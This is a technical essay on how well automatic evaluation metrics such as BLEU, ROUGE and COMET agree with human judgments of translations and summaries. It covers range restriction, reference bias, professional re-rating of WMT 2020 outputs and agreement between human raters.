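The pattern stayed the same when Mathur and colleagues kept only the neural systems that researchers had submitted, so system-dependent bias against rule-based programs doesn't explain these results. ESIM, chrF and YiSi-1, which compares the meanings of words using a language model's numerical representations of them, made fewer errors than BLEU. But for each of the five metrics compared, more than half of its errors were ones that all four others also made, so agreement among several metrics is weaker evidence than it looks.

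*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reported a similar result for summarisation. When the difference between two systems' scores was as small as it usually is in practice, ROUGE's estimated correlation with human judgment was close to zero.

### Why correlations fall among similar systems

A simple model shows how far a correlation falls through range restriction alone, when the systems lie closer together in quality but the metric's errors stay the same. It is the formula from the previous section without the term for system type. If M is a system's metric score and Q its quality, then

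M = a + bQ + e

where a and b are constants and e is an error unrelated to quality. Write σ for the standard deviation of quality among the systems, and s for that of the error. The squared correlation between metric and quality is the share of the variance in M that comes from quality:

r² = b²σ² / (b²σ² + s²)

Rearranging this gives the error variance in terms of the correlation:

s² = b²σ² (1 − r²) / r²

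Now suppose a new group of systems has a standard deviation of quality of uσ, while a, b and s stay the same. If u is 0.5, for instance, the new systems differ half as much in quality as the old ones. The new squared correlation is

r′² = b²u²σ² / (b²u²σ² + s²)

Substituting the expression for s² cancels b and σ, and taking the square root leaves

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For a metric that starts at r = 0.9 and a group with half the original spread, the numerator is 0.45 and the denominator is √(0.19 + 0.2025), or 0.627, so the new correlation is 0.72. The last column of the table gives the chance that the metric ranks two systems correctly when their quality differs by one standard deviation of their own group. This calculation assumes normally distributed errors that are independent between systems.

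| Spread of quality relative to the original (u) | Correlation | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 56% |

The metric in the last row is exactly as accurate as the one in the first, but it is hardly better than a coin toss at choosing between two typical systems in its group. Suppose its errors are equivalent to about 4 points on a 100-point quality scale. That is good enough when competing systems are 15 points apart, but of little use when they are 1 point apart. The same metric therefore becomes less useful when the weak systems leave the competition and the strong ones become more alike.

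A longer test set solves only part of the problem, because it reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. Each wrong choice does less harm when the systems are nearly equal. But developers often improve a system through many small changes, and they can't reliably choose among them if the metric's scores don't show which ones help.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that noise in the human ratings also limits the correlation any metric can reach. This limit falls as systems get closer in quality. If 95% of the variance in human scores reflects real quality, a perfect metric would correlate with those scores at 0.97. If the standard deviation of quality were a quarter as large and the noise stayed the same, the perfect metric would reach only 0.74.

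The English–German results can be used to check the model. Removing the two outliers reduced the spread in quality, and a u of 0.35 reproduces BLEU's fall from 0.97 to 0.81. The same u must apply to every other metric, because the systems and human ratings are the same. The table compares the model's predictions with the correlations that Mathur and colleagues report. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, and YiSi-2 compares the translation directly with the source.

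| Metric | All 22 systems | Predicted for 20 systems | Measured for 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 (fitted) | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| BLEU, another implementation | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | 0.65 | −0.01 |

For the first five metrics, the narrower spread accounts for almost the whole fall in correlation. The second implementation of BLEU did worse than predicted, though its correlation of 0.42 is within the range that chance allows with 20 systems. YiSi-2's result is outside that range. It gave the worst system a low score, which was enough for a correlation of 0.92, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to their quality.

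### Telling range restriction from larger errors

A fall in correlation alone can't show whether a metric has become less accurate. One way to check is to compare groups of systems that cover equally wide ranges of quality, such as human ratings of 60 to 70 and 80 to 90. If the systems are similarly spread out within each group but the correlation is lower in the upper one, either the metric's errors are larger there or its scores change less with quality. Mathur and colleagues' rolling windows kept the number of systems constant but not their spread, so they only partly meet this requirement. A proper test needs many more systems than a single language pair usually has.

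Another way is to measure the errors directly. If one fits a straight line that predicts the metric score from the human rating, the typical distance of the systems from the line is

residual error = (standard deviation of the metric scores) × √(1 − r²)

Suppose BLEU scores in an older competition had a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.9 with human ratings, which gives a residual error of 2.2 points. In a newer competition, the standard deviation is 2.45 and the correlation only 0.46, but the residual error is still 2.2 points, so BLEU is as accurate as before. If the residual error had risen to 4 points, BLEU would have become less accurate. The comparison is fair only if both competitions use similar texts and references, since these affect the scale of BLEU scores. Noisier human ratings can also increase the residual error.

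A study of translations from ancient Greek shows how much the spread of quality matters. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate ten passages from each of two works by the physician Galen, an exposition of his theory of bodily mixtures and a collection of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English before. At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation using a version of MQM and settled their disagreements by discussion. On a scale with a maximum of 100, the 30 translations of the theoretical work averaged 95.2 (standard deviation 4.8), while those of the recipes averaged 79.9 (standard deviation 26.2).

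None of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the specialists' scores on the theoretical work (coefficients ranged from −0.10 to 0.13), but five correlated significantly on the recipes. There, the coefficient was 0.85 for BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's representations of their words, 0.62 for COMET and 0.42 for BLEU. Zainaldin and colleagues concluded that the metrics track large differences in quality but cannot distinguish among good translations.

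Range restriction alone would produce nearly the same result. The ratio of the two standard deviations, u, is 0.18. If the metrics' errors stayed the same size, BERTScore's correlation should fall from 0.85 to 0.28, COMET's from 0.62 to 0.14 and BLEU's from 0.42 to 0.08. In a sample of 30, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant, so none of these predicted correlations would normally be significant. BERTScore's actual correlation of −0.10 is barely within the range that chance could produce. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the metrics were less accurate on the good translations, although they were useless for ranking them. The comparison is also imperfect because the theoretical work had two reference translations and the recipes had one.

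Much of the agreement on the recipes came from two passages full of rare drug names, which all three models translated badly. When Zainaldin and colleagues used rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme cases, only BERTScore and COMET remained significant. Even COMET barely penalized some failures. ChatGPT's version of one of these passages contained 13 critical errors and received 0 from the specialists, but its COMET score of 73.3 was only 3 points below the average for the recipes. BLEU made the opposite error, scoring a Claude translation 13.8 when the specialists rated it 97.9.

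The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, since a larger study also found it. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten translation systems on 5,624 lines of film and television dialogue. For each line, a language model wrote a checklist of what the translation had to convey, including tone and politeness, and judged whether the translation met each item. The study then correlated the share of items passed with the scores of four metrics, separately for each system. The correlation fell sharply as the systems became more capable, and each estimate was accurate to within 0.03. Every metric appeared to perform better when strong and weak systems were pooled.

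The strongest systems' outputs also varied least in quality. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro outputs that a metric scored in its bottom quarter, 62% to 70% still passed at least nine-tenths of their checklist, so range restriction may explain much of this decline too. The checklists also cover more than the accuracy that the metrics are meant to measure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was itself the main judge, so the results do not directly test the metrics against human ratings.

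Comparing several translations of the same source prevents differences in text difficulty from affecting the correlation and provides far more data than comparing whole systems. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with WMT's 2023 data. For each source, they correlated the translations' metric scores with their MQM scores, then averaged the correlations. They repeated this for sources whose translations were all high-quality, meaning that annotators had found no major errors in them. To rule out an effect of sample size, they drew samples of the same size from the full data. The table gives Spearman's coefficient for English–German.

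| Metric | All translations | High-quality translations only |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Every metric did worse on the high-quality translations. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this happens because the human scores there lie in a narrow range and are often tied. However, range restriction should affect metrics with the same initial correlation equally, and the last four metrics in the table all started at about 0.46. COMET lost more than half of its correlation, while GEMBA-MQM lost only a fifth. The formula for r′ applies only roughly to rank correlations with many ties, but a gap this wide suggests that some metrics are worse than others at judging good translations. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts the language model GPT-4 to list errors, can give two flawless translations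 the same score, whereas most of the other metrics rarely predict ties.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether metrics give a score at or near the maximum to translations in which annotators found no errors. This test doesn't depend on how much the translations differ in quality. Nine of the 15 metrics failed it. GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4, was the best at identifying error-free translations, but it also often reported no errors in GPT-4's own translations where annotators had marked some.

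## The re-rating of 2020 translations by professional translators

When a metric and a group of human raters disagree, the raters may be wrong. Ma and colleagues allowed for this in 2019 by making their conclusion about BLEU conditional on sound human assessments. Good translations are harder to rate than bad ones because their mistakes are subtle, and hurried or inexpert readers miss them. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers had tested them on older, weaker translation systems. The evidence for BLEU also came from such systems.

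In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues checked official human ratings of translations from WMT's 2020 competition by having professional translators rate those translations again.

### How the translators rated

The study covered 1,418 segments translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. The German set had seven machine translations and three human ones, and the English set had eight machine translations and two human ones. One of the human German translations, Human-P, was a paraphrase in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could without changing its meaning.

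For each language pair, six translators marked errors under MQM with the whole document in view, and three of them rated each segment. Major and minor errors generally had the same weights as in WMT's 2025 evaluation, and a segment too garbled to analyse added 25 penalty points, so a lower total is better. Translators differed in strictness. For Chinese–English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. However, each translator marked all ten versions of the same documents, so a strict translator was strict on every version.

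The official English–German ratings came from 100 researchers and translators, who compared the translations with the source. The official Chinese–English ratings came from 115 crowd workers, who compared the translations with a reference translation. After quality control, both language pairs had fewer than one rating per segment on average.

Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a second group of six translators score everything on the same 0-to-6 scale, to separate the effect of the raters from that of the method.

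### How the rankings changed

The table shows the English–German results.

| Version | Official WMT rank | Crowd workers' rank (0–6 scale) | Translators' rank (0–6 scale) | MQM points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human-P (paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2.33 |
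| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

Both groups of translators put all three human versions ahead of every machine translation, whereas the official raters had put the paraphrase last. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. Under MQM, a rater has to point to a specific error, which makes it harder to mark a translation down just for not being literal.

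The change was larger for Chinese–English. The official ratings had placed the one human translation they covered ninth of nine, while the translators ranked both human versions above every machine, at 3.43 and 3.62 points against 5.03 for the best machine. Spearman's coefficient between the official and MQM rankings is −0.05 for Chinese–English and 0.43 for English–German. The use of a reference in the official ratings may have contributed to the difference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) had warned that raters in WMT's 2019 German–English evaluation, which had the same set-up, could have penalised a second human translation for differing from the reference.

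There are good reasons to trust the translators more than the crowd workers. The two groups of translators worked separately, with different methods, and ranked the versions in nearly the same order. They also separated the versions more clearly. On the same 0–6 scale, the translators' English–German averages ran from 3.32 to 5.16, and the crowd workers' only from 4.85 to 5.31. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) had already found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine translation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd workers, though, because each segment had three ratings from translators and only one from the crowd.

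### How the metrics' standing changed

Freitag and colleagues then recomputed the correlations for the metrics entered at WMT in 2020, using the same metric scores but the new human ratings. The table gives the system-level correlations, averaged over the metrics.

| Measure | English–German, official | English–German, MQM | Chinese–English, official | Chinese–English, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
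| Pearson's r | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Kendall's tau, overlap metrics only | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Kendall's tau, human translations included | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Most metrics agreed better with the translators than with the official raters. For English–German, a tau of 0.64 means that the average metric put 82% of system pairs in the same order as the translators, while the official raters did so for 14 of 21 pairs, or 67%. For Chinese–English, the figures are 72% and 64%. The average metric was therefore closer to the translators than the human ratings WMT had used to validate it. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only seven or eight machine systems, and the Chinese–English correlations were on average not statistically significant.

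For Chinese–English, overlap metrics correlated less with the professional translators' ratings than with the official ones. The official raters had compared each translation with a reference, as BLEU does, and may also have favored the reference's wording. If so, the earlier correlation was partly due to a bias that the raters and the metrics shared. Coughlin had suspected the same bias in her raters in 2003.

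The last row of the table is evidence of another bias, a system-dependent one: the metrics scored the human translations too low compared with the machine translations. The translators rated the human translations well above the machine translations, so including them widened the range of quality. If range restriction were the metrics' only problem, their correlation with the MQM ratings should have risen, but for English–German it fell from 0.64 to 0.12. This reverses the pattern of 2002, when BLEU easily separated human translations from machine translations.

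### References that reward literal translation

Part of this bias comes from the references. Human translators tend to follow the word order and structure of the source, which makes their sentences less natural than text written directly in the target language. Researchers call this style translationese. An overlap metric that uses such references gives higher scores to systems that also translate literally.

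Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this on WMT's 2019 English–German systems. They had linguists paraphrase the official reference as much as possible. One English headline was "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The German reference keeps the English order, while one paraphrase means roughly that the problems of Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin.

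With the paraphrased reference, BLEU's Kendall correlation with the official 2019 ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79 over all 22 systems. On the 2018 systems it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. The gain was much larger among the seven systems that the raters placed highest in 2019, where Pearson's correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.93. Facebook's system, the raters' favourite, had the second-lowest BLEU score of the seven with the standard reference and the highest with the paraphrase. Seven systems are a small sample, but Ma and colleagues had found that BLEU failed in this group. References were therefore probably one cause of that failure, and the 2019 ratings, whatever their faults, contained some information about the best systems.

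BLEU scores fell from around 44 points to around 14 when the paraphrase replaced the standard reference, because far fewer word sequences matched. The matches that disappeared were often uninformative. For Facebook's system, the most frequent four-token match with the standard reference was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrase, the most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

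A further test used three systems, one trained only on existing translations and two designed to produce more natural German. One of these two used back-translation, which adds training examples made by machine-translating German text into English. The other used automatic post-editing, in which a second program rewrites the output.

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
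|---|---|---|---|
| Existing translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scores against the standard reference rank the worst system first, 1.5 points above the best. A developer who relied on these scores would have rejected both improvements. Scores against the paraphrase give the right order, but the margins of 0.2 points are too small to rely on for a new pair of systems.

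BLEU was more valid with the paraphrase as its reference than with the official reference, even though raters scored the paraphrase lower for adequacy (81.8 against 85.3). Freitag and colleagues suspected that the raters undervalued paraphrases because free translations are harder to judge. The 2021 re-rating partly supports them. The translators ranked Human-P above every machine, but they also found more errors in it than in the ordinary human translations. Adding references didn't help much. BLEU's correlation was 0.75 with two standard references and stayed at 0.75 when both paraphrases were added, since most of what matches a paraphrase also matches a standard reference.

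### When the reference is no longer the best translation

References can also be worse than the translations they are used to score. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the ranks of human references in WMT's MQM data. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference's segments, depending on the pair. In 2025, human references were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

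Lavie and colleagues used the 2025 data to estimate how poor references affect metrics. They compared each metric's average system-level agreement with human raters between two groups of language pairs. In five pairs, the reference alone ranked first. In the other three, it ranked in the middle: about 10th of 19 systems for English–Russian, 12th of 19 for English–Chinese and 10th of 21 for Czech–German.

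| Metric | Uses a reference | Change where the reference ranked in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.151 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | No | −0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | No | +0.178 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | No | +0.199 |

The contrast is consistent with poor references misleading the metrics that depend on them most, but the two groups of languages also differ in other ways. The group with top-ranked references includes English–Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human raters gave those translations scores near zero. BLEU could detect many of them because their words differ from the Egyptian reference, whereas language-model judges without a reference tended to accept them. This one language pair could raise BLEU's average and lower the judges' average in that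 group, whatever the quality of the references. With eight language pairs in all, the figure of 0.15 is only a rough indication of the harm done by poor references.

A middling rank for the reference may be a rating error, as it was in 2020. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists re-rate the English–Russian reference and the translations from seven of the best systems at WMT 2024. The linguists spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each segment and marked an average of 4.66 errors in it, while WMT's annotators spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. In-house evaluators who followed WMT's protocol found an average of 3.34, so most of the difference came from the annotators and the time they took.

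In the official scores for the same segments, seven of the eight versions were statistically indistinguishable. The linguists' scores separated the eight into seven groups. The reference rose from third place to first in their overall scores for accuracy and fluency, with a lead of 0.07 points on a 100-point scale. In their error counts, it fell from first to third, behind two machine systems. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent. Most of the team work for Yandex, whose own system came fifth in both the official and the new overall scores.

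### How closely human raters agree

Careful annotators still disagree about where errors are and how severe they are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared three independent rounds of MQM annotation from WMT 2023, using F1 to measure agreement. When two annotators mark the same number of errors, F1 is the share of one annotator's errors that the other also marked. It was 0.51 when any overlap between the marked passages counted as a match. When the severity also had to match, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. As systems improve, minor errors make up more of the difference between them, so comparisons depend more on the errors that annotators agree on least.

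*LQM* (2026) reports higher agreement on where the errors are, but its annotators also agreed less on the details. On 377 items that two people had annotated, F1 was 0.82 when the marked passages only had to overlap, and 0.39 when the annotators also had to agree on the type and severity of the error.

Almaghout and colleagues also measured agreement on whole scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with numerical scores. Alpha was below 0.667, the customary minimum for tentative conclusions, for nearly all language pairs in the 2025 data, although they caution that this threshold may be unrealistic for a subjective task. The main exception was English–Egyptian Arabic, where alpha exceeded 0.90 because about 60% of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. People agree more easily when some translations are clearly bad, so range restriction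 affects agreement between humans as well.

Noisy ratings limit even a perfect metric's correlation, as the previous section explained, but they limit the agreement between two raters more. If R is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from quality, a perfect metric correlates with one rater at √R, while two raters correlate with each other at only R. Averaging k ratings per segment raises R to

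Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With three ratings, an R of 0.5 rises to 0.75, and the perfect metric's correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.87.

An imperfect metric can therefore correlate better with a human rater than a second human does. With R at 0.5, a metric that correlates with true quality at 0.9 would correlate with one rater at 0.64, while two raters would correlate with each other at 0.5. The metric has an advantage because its score contains less random error than a single person's rating. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are unrelated. If they all undervalue free translations, they will agree closely on scores that are too low.

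Errors on individual segments matter less for whole systems, because many cancel out in the average. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing their full ranking with an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9 would take 951 MQM ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, propose comparing a metric's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans on the same kind of text. A metric that agrees with raters at 0.69 is doing well if the raters agree with each other at 0.70, and poorly if they agree at 0.95. They had the same annotators rate the same six translation systems on news and on two technical subjects. On chemical texts, the metrics agreed with humans at only 0.78 to 0.83, while the human annotators reached 0.96, although the metrics had at first appeared to perform well on the unfamiliar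 subjects. Averaging several annotations raised agreement between humans by up to 0.11, so the benchmark depends on how many ratings go into it.

### Why the old correlations do not form one series

The human side of WMT's comparisons has changed repeatedly since 2006.

| Years | Main rating task | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Adequacy and fluency, five-point scales | Competition participants |
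| 2008–2016 | Ranking competing translations | Competition participants |
| 2017–2020 | Direct assessment, 0 to 100 | Researchers, translators and crowd workers |
| 2025 | Error marking (ESA or MQM) | Professional annotators |

In the 2021 study, using new raters and a new rating method raised the metrics' average Pearson correlation for English–German by 0.34. In the figures that Reiter collected, BLEU's average correlation for the same language pair rose by a similar amount, 0.36, from 2007–2012 to 2013–2016. Better human ratings could in principle explain a rise of that size, and worse ratings could hide one.

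No single correction would make results from different years comparable. Careless ratings lower a metric's correlation with human scores, but raters raise it if they favor wording close to the reference, which the metric also rewards. The systems also change, and Shayegh and Kazemi showed that the mix of systems affects whether adequacy or fluency decides the human ranking. Even MQM error scores cannot be compared across years, as Kim and colleagues note, because the raters, guidelines and types of text differ.

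Comparing metrics within a single year avoids some of these problems, but the ranking of metrics also changed when the translators replaced the official raters. To find out whether BLEU has become less valid over time, researchers would need equally skilled raters to re-rate translations from several years under one protocol. The 2021 study covered only one year and two language pairs.

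## ROUGE and the summaries of large language models

The evidence on BLEU comes from translation, where the source text determines the content of the output. A summary writer also has to choose what to leave out, so two good summaries of the same article can differ in content as well as wording. For *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues asked people to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, but three or more of the five annotators agreed on an average of only 0.6 of them. When annotators had to answer three set questions in their summaries, the figure rose to 1.4. A single reference summary therefore reflects one person's choice of content, and systems that make similar choices tend to score higher on ROUGE.

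### How Lin tested ROUGE

Lin's 2004 paper *ROUGE* compared the metric with human scores from the 2001 to 2003 Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a summarisation contest. A simple human evaluation on that scale took more than 3,000 hours. To produce the human score, called content coverage, a judge went through a single human-written summary one sentence or clause at a time and estimated how much of the content of each was in the machine's summary.

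The table gives Pearson's correlation between the systems' average ROUGE and coverage scores, using one reference.

| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article in 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article in 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article in 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
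| Several articles in 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Lin concluded that ROUGE worked well for summaries of single articles. He suspected that the correlations were lower for summaries of several articles because few of those summaries had been judged. The choice of variant also mattered a great deal. On the 2001 multi-article task, ignoring common words such as "the" raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.48 to 0.86. Lin tested 17 variants in six settings each, with only 10 to 18 systems per contest, so some combinations would have done well by luck.

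The 2002 single-article results are suspiciously uniform. Even ROUGE-9, which counts only nine-word sequences, correlated with coverage at 0.97. One or two very bad systems could have produced this pattern, as the worst English–German system did at WMT in 2019, but Lin does not give the systems' individual scores.

A more basic limitation is that coverage, like ROUGE, measures overlap with a reference, although a person judges that overlap by meaning. The correlations show that counting shared words is a fair substitute for estimating shared content, but they provide little evidence about whether a summary is readable or its other statements are true.

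### The dispute over high-scoring summaries

By 2019, summarisation systems typically scored higher than the best entries in the contests that researchers had used to validate metrics. No human ratings existed for summaries in this higher range, so *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) tested whether the metrics at least agreed with one another there.

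Peyrard used news topics from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC. He generated about 1,760 summaries per topic with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines candidate summaries and keeps the best, and optimised some of them for each of five metrics. He classed a summary as high-scoring if it beat LexRank, a standard baseline program, on at least one metric. About 102 per topic qualified.

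The Kendall correlation between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 among the original contest summaries but −0.19 among the high-scoring summaries. Even between ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which both work with two-word sequences, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.28. A developer who improved a good summariser according to one metric could therefore easily make it worse according to another. Peyrard argued that range restriction did not explain the drop, because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range of scores and the contest summaries only 35%.

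Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They sampled the same TAC summaries and generated about 419 more for each of nearly 11,000 news articles from CNN/DailyMail. For each source, they divided the range of average scores into three equal-width bands and compared six metrics within each band. The following figures are Kendall correlations averaged over all 15 pairs of metrics.

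| Collection | Whole range | Low band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The metrics agreed with each other much less within any band than over the whole range, and on TAC they agreed most in the top band. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that agreement depends on the width of the range, not its position. They counted only statistically significant correlations, which inflates all the figures, but the difference between the whole range and the bands is large.

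A narrow range of scores can reduce a correlation to zero, but it does not explain why Peyrard found negative correlations. His selection rule may be responsible. He kept only summaries that beat the baseline on at least one metric, which removed those that did badly on all of them. If two metrics are unrelated and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, discarding every summary below 0.5 on both leaves a Pearson correlation of −0.36, because any remaining summary that is low on one metric must be high on the other. Bhandari and colleagues defined their top band by average score instead, and within it ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49.

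The five metrics that Peyrard used had Kendall correlations of about 0.4 with human ratings on the original contest summaries, but neither study had human ratings for the summaries that the genetic algorithm produced. When two metrics rank a pair of summaries differently, at least one is wrong, but only human ratings can show which. Peyrard also cites Rankel and colleagues, who found in 2013 that ROUGE's correlation with human ratings fell when they looked only at the best systems. This finding is open to the same doubt as WMT's in 2019, because the best systems also tend to be close in quality.

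### Human ratings of neural summarisers

Kryściński and colleagues collected human ratings of summaries that 13 newer neural systems wrote for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Five people rated each summary for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation with relevance was 0.07, and Kendall's coefficient, which compares rankings instead of raw scores, was 0.29.

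These numbers are much lower than Lin's, but the two studies measured different things. Lin correlated averages over at least 29 summaries per system, whereas the 0.07 comes from individual scores, which are much noisier. The 13 systems also had very similar ROUGE-1 scores, between 39.5 and 41.6. Five scored below 40.2, the score for copying the first three sentences of each article.

Using several references instead of one did not help. ROUGE-1's correlation with relevance was 0.03 with five references and 0.05 with ten. Some of the original references were faulty. About 4% of those in the test set contained links to other stories, leftover web code or similar debris.

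ROUGE is also poor at detecting false statements. Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 summaries by abstractive systems, which write new sentences instead of copying them from the article, and found factual errors in 60. In one case, a teacher had tackled a student who opened fire at a school, but the summary said the teacher had opened fire. Most of the words in such a sentence are right, so it can still match a reference well.

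In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) used a stricter form of human evaluation. Annotators marked the errors in ten systems' summaries of 150 articles, following a scheme based on MQM. Each error carried a penalty of 1, 5 or 10 points depending on its type and position, and the total penalty, adjusted for length, was converted into a score out of 100. Across systems, ROUGE-1 correlated with this score at 0.78, ROUGE-2 at 0.73 and ROUGE-L at 0.52. Across individual summaries, the correlations were 0.40, 0.32 and 0.32.

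ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.78 depends heavily on one early neural system, which scored 36.6 while every other system scored at least 68. Without that system, the correlation is 0.46. The formula for range restriction predicts 0.49, so the narrower spread of quality accounts for nearly all of the drop.

ROUGE-1 scores were also far off for two of the remaining systems. TextRank, an older program that picks sentences from anywhere in the article, had a ROUGE-1 score of 33.8, close to the worst system's 31.9, but the annotators gave it 77.1. Bottom-Up, which first selects phrases and then writes sentences around them, came fifth by ROUGE-1 and ninth by the annotators' scores. Its summaries misrepresented the article 68 times, compared with 14 times for a similar system without the selection step. Leaving out TextRank as well raises the correlation among the other eight systems to 0.69.

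### What a small gain in ROUGE is worth

Researchers usually use ROUGE to compare summarisers of similar quality. In a survey of recent papers, Deutsch and colleagues found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. In 2022, they examined how often people would agree that the system with such a lead was better. They used two existing sets of human ratings, SummEval (16 systems) and REALSumm (25 systems), and changed the usual calculation in two ways.

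Deutsch and colleagues first computed each system's ROUGE score on all 11,490 articles in the test set. Earlier studies had used only the 100 articles whose summaries people had rated, although researchers who publish ROUGE scores compute them on the full set. The change removed about 99% of the random variation in the metric scores and narrowed the confidence intervals around the correlations by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. The average human ratings still came from 100 articles and remained noisy. Deutsch and colleagues estimated that system rankings based on two sets of human ratings, each on a different 100 articles, would have a Kendall correlation of only 0.80 to 0.85.

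Second, they restricted the correlation to pairs of systems with close ROUGE scores. The usual Kendall coefficient counts every pair, including those 5 or 10 points apart, which almost any metric would order correctly. The table shows the results for pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points of each other.

| Ratings | All pairs | Pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

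With 16 systems there are 120 pairs, and about a fifth of them, or 24, were this close. A coefficient of 0.08 corresponds to 13 correct decisions and 11 wrong ones. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct decisions would be about 34% to 74%. The pairs share systems, so the real uncertainty is greater. ROUGE might therefore be either somewhat useful or useless for judging small differences.

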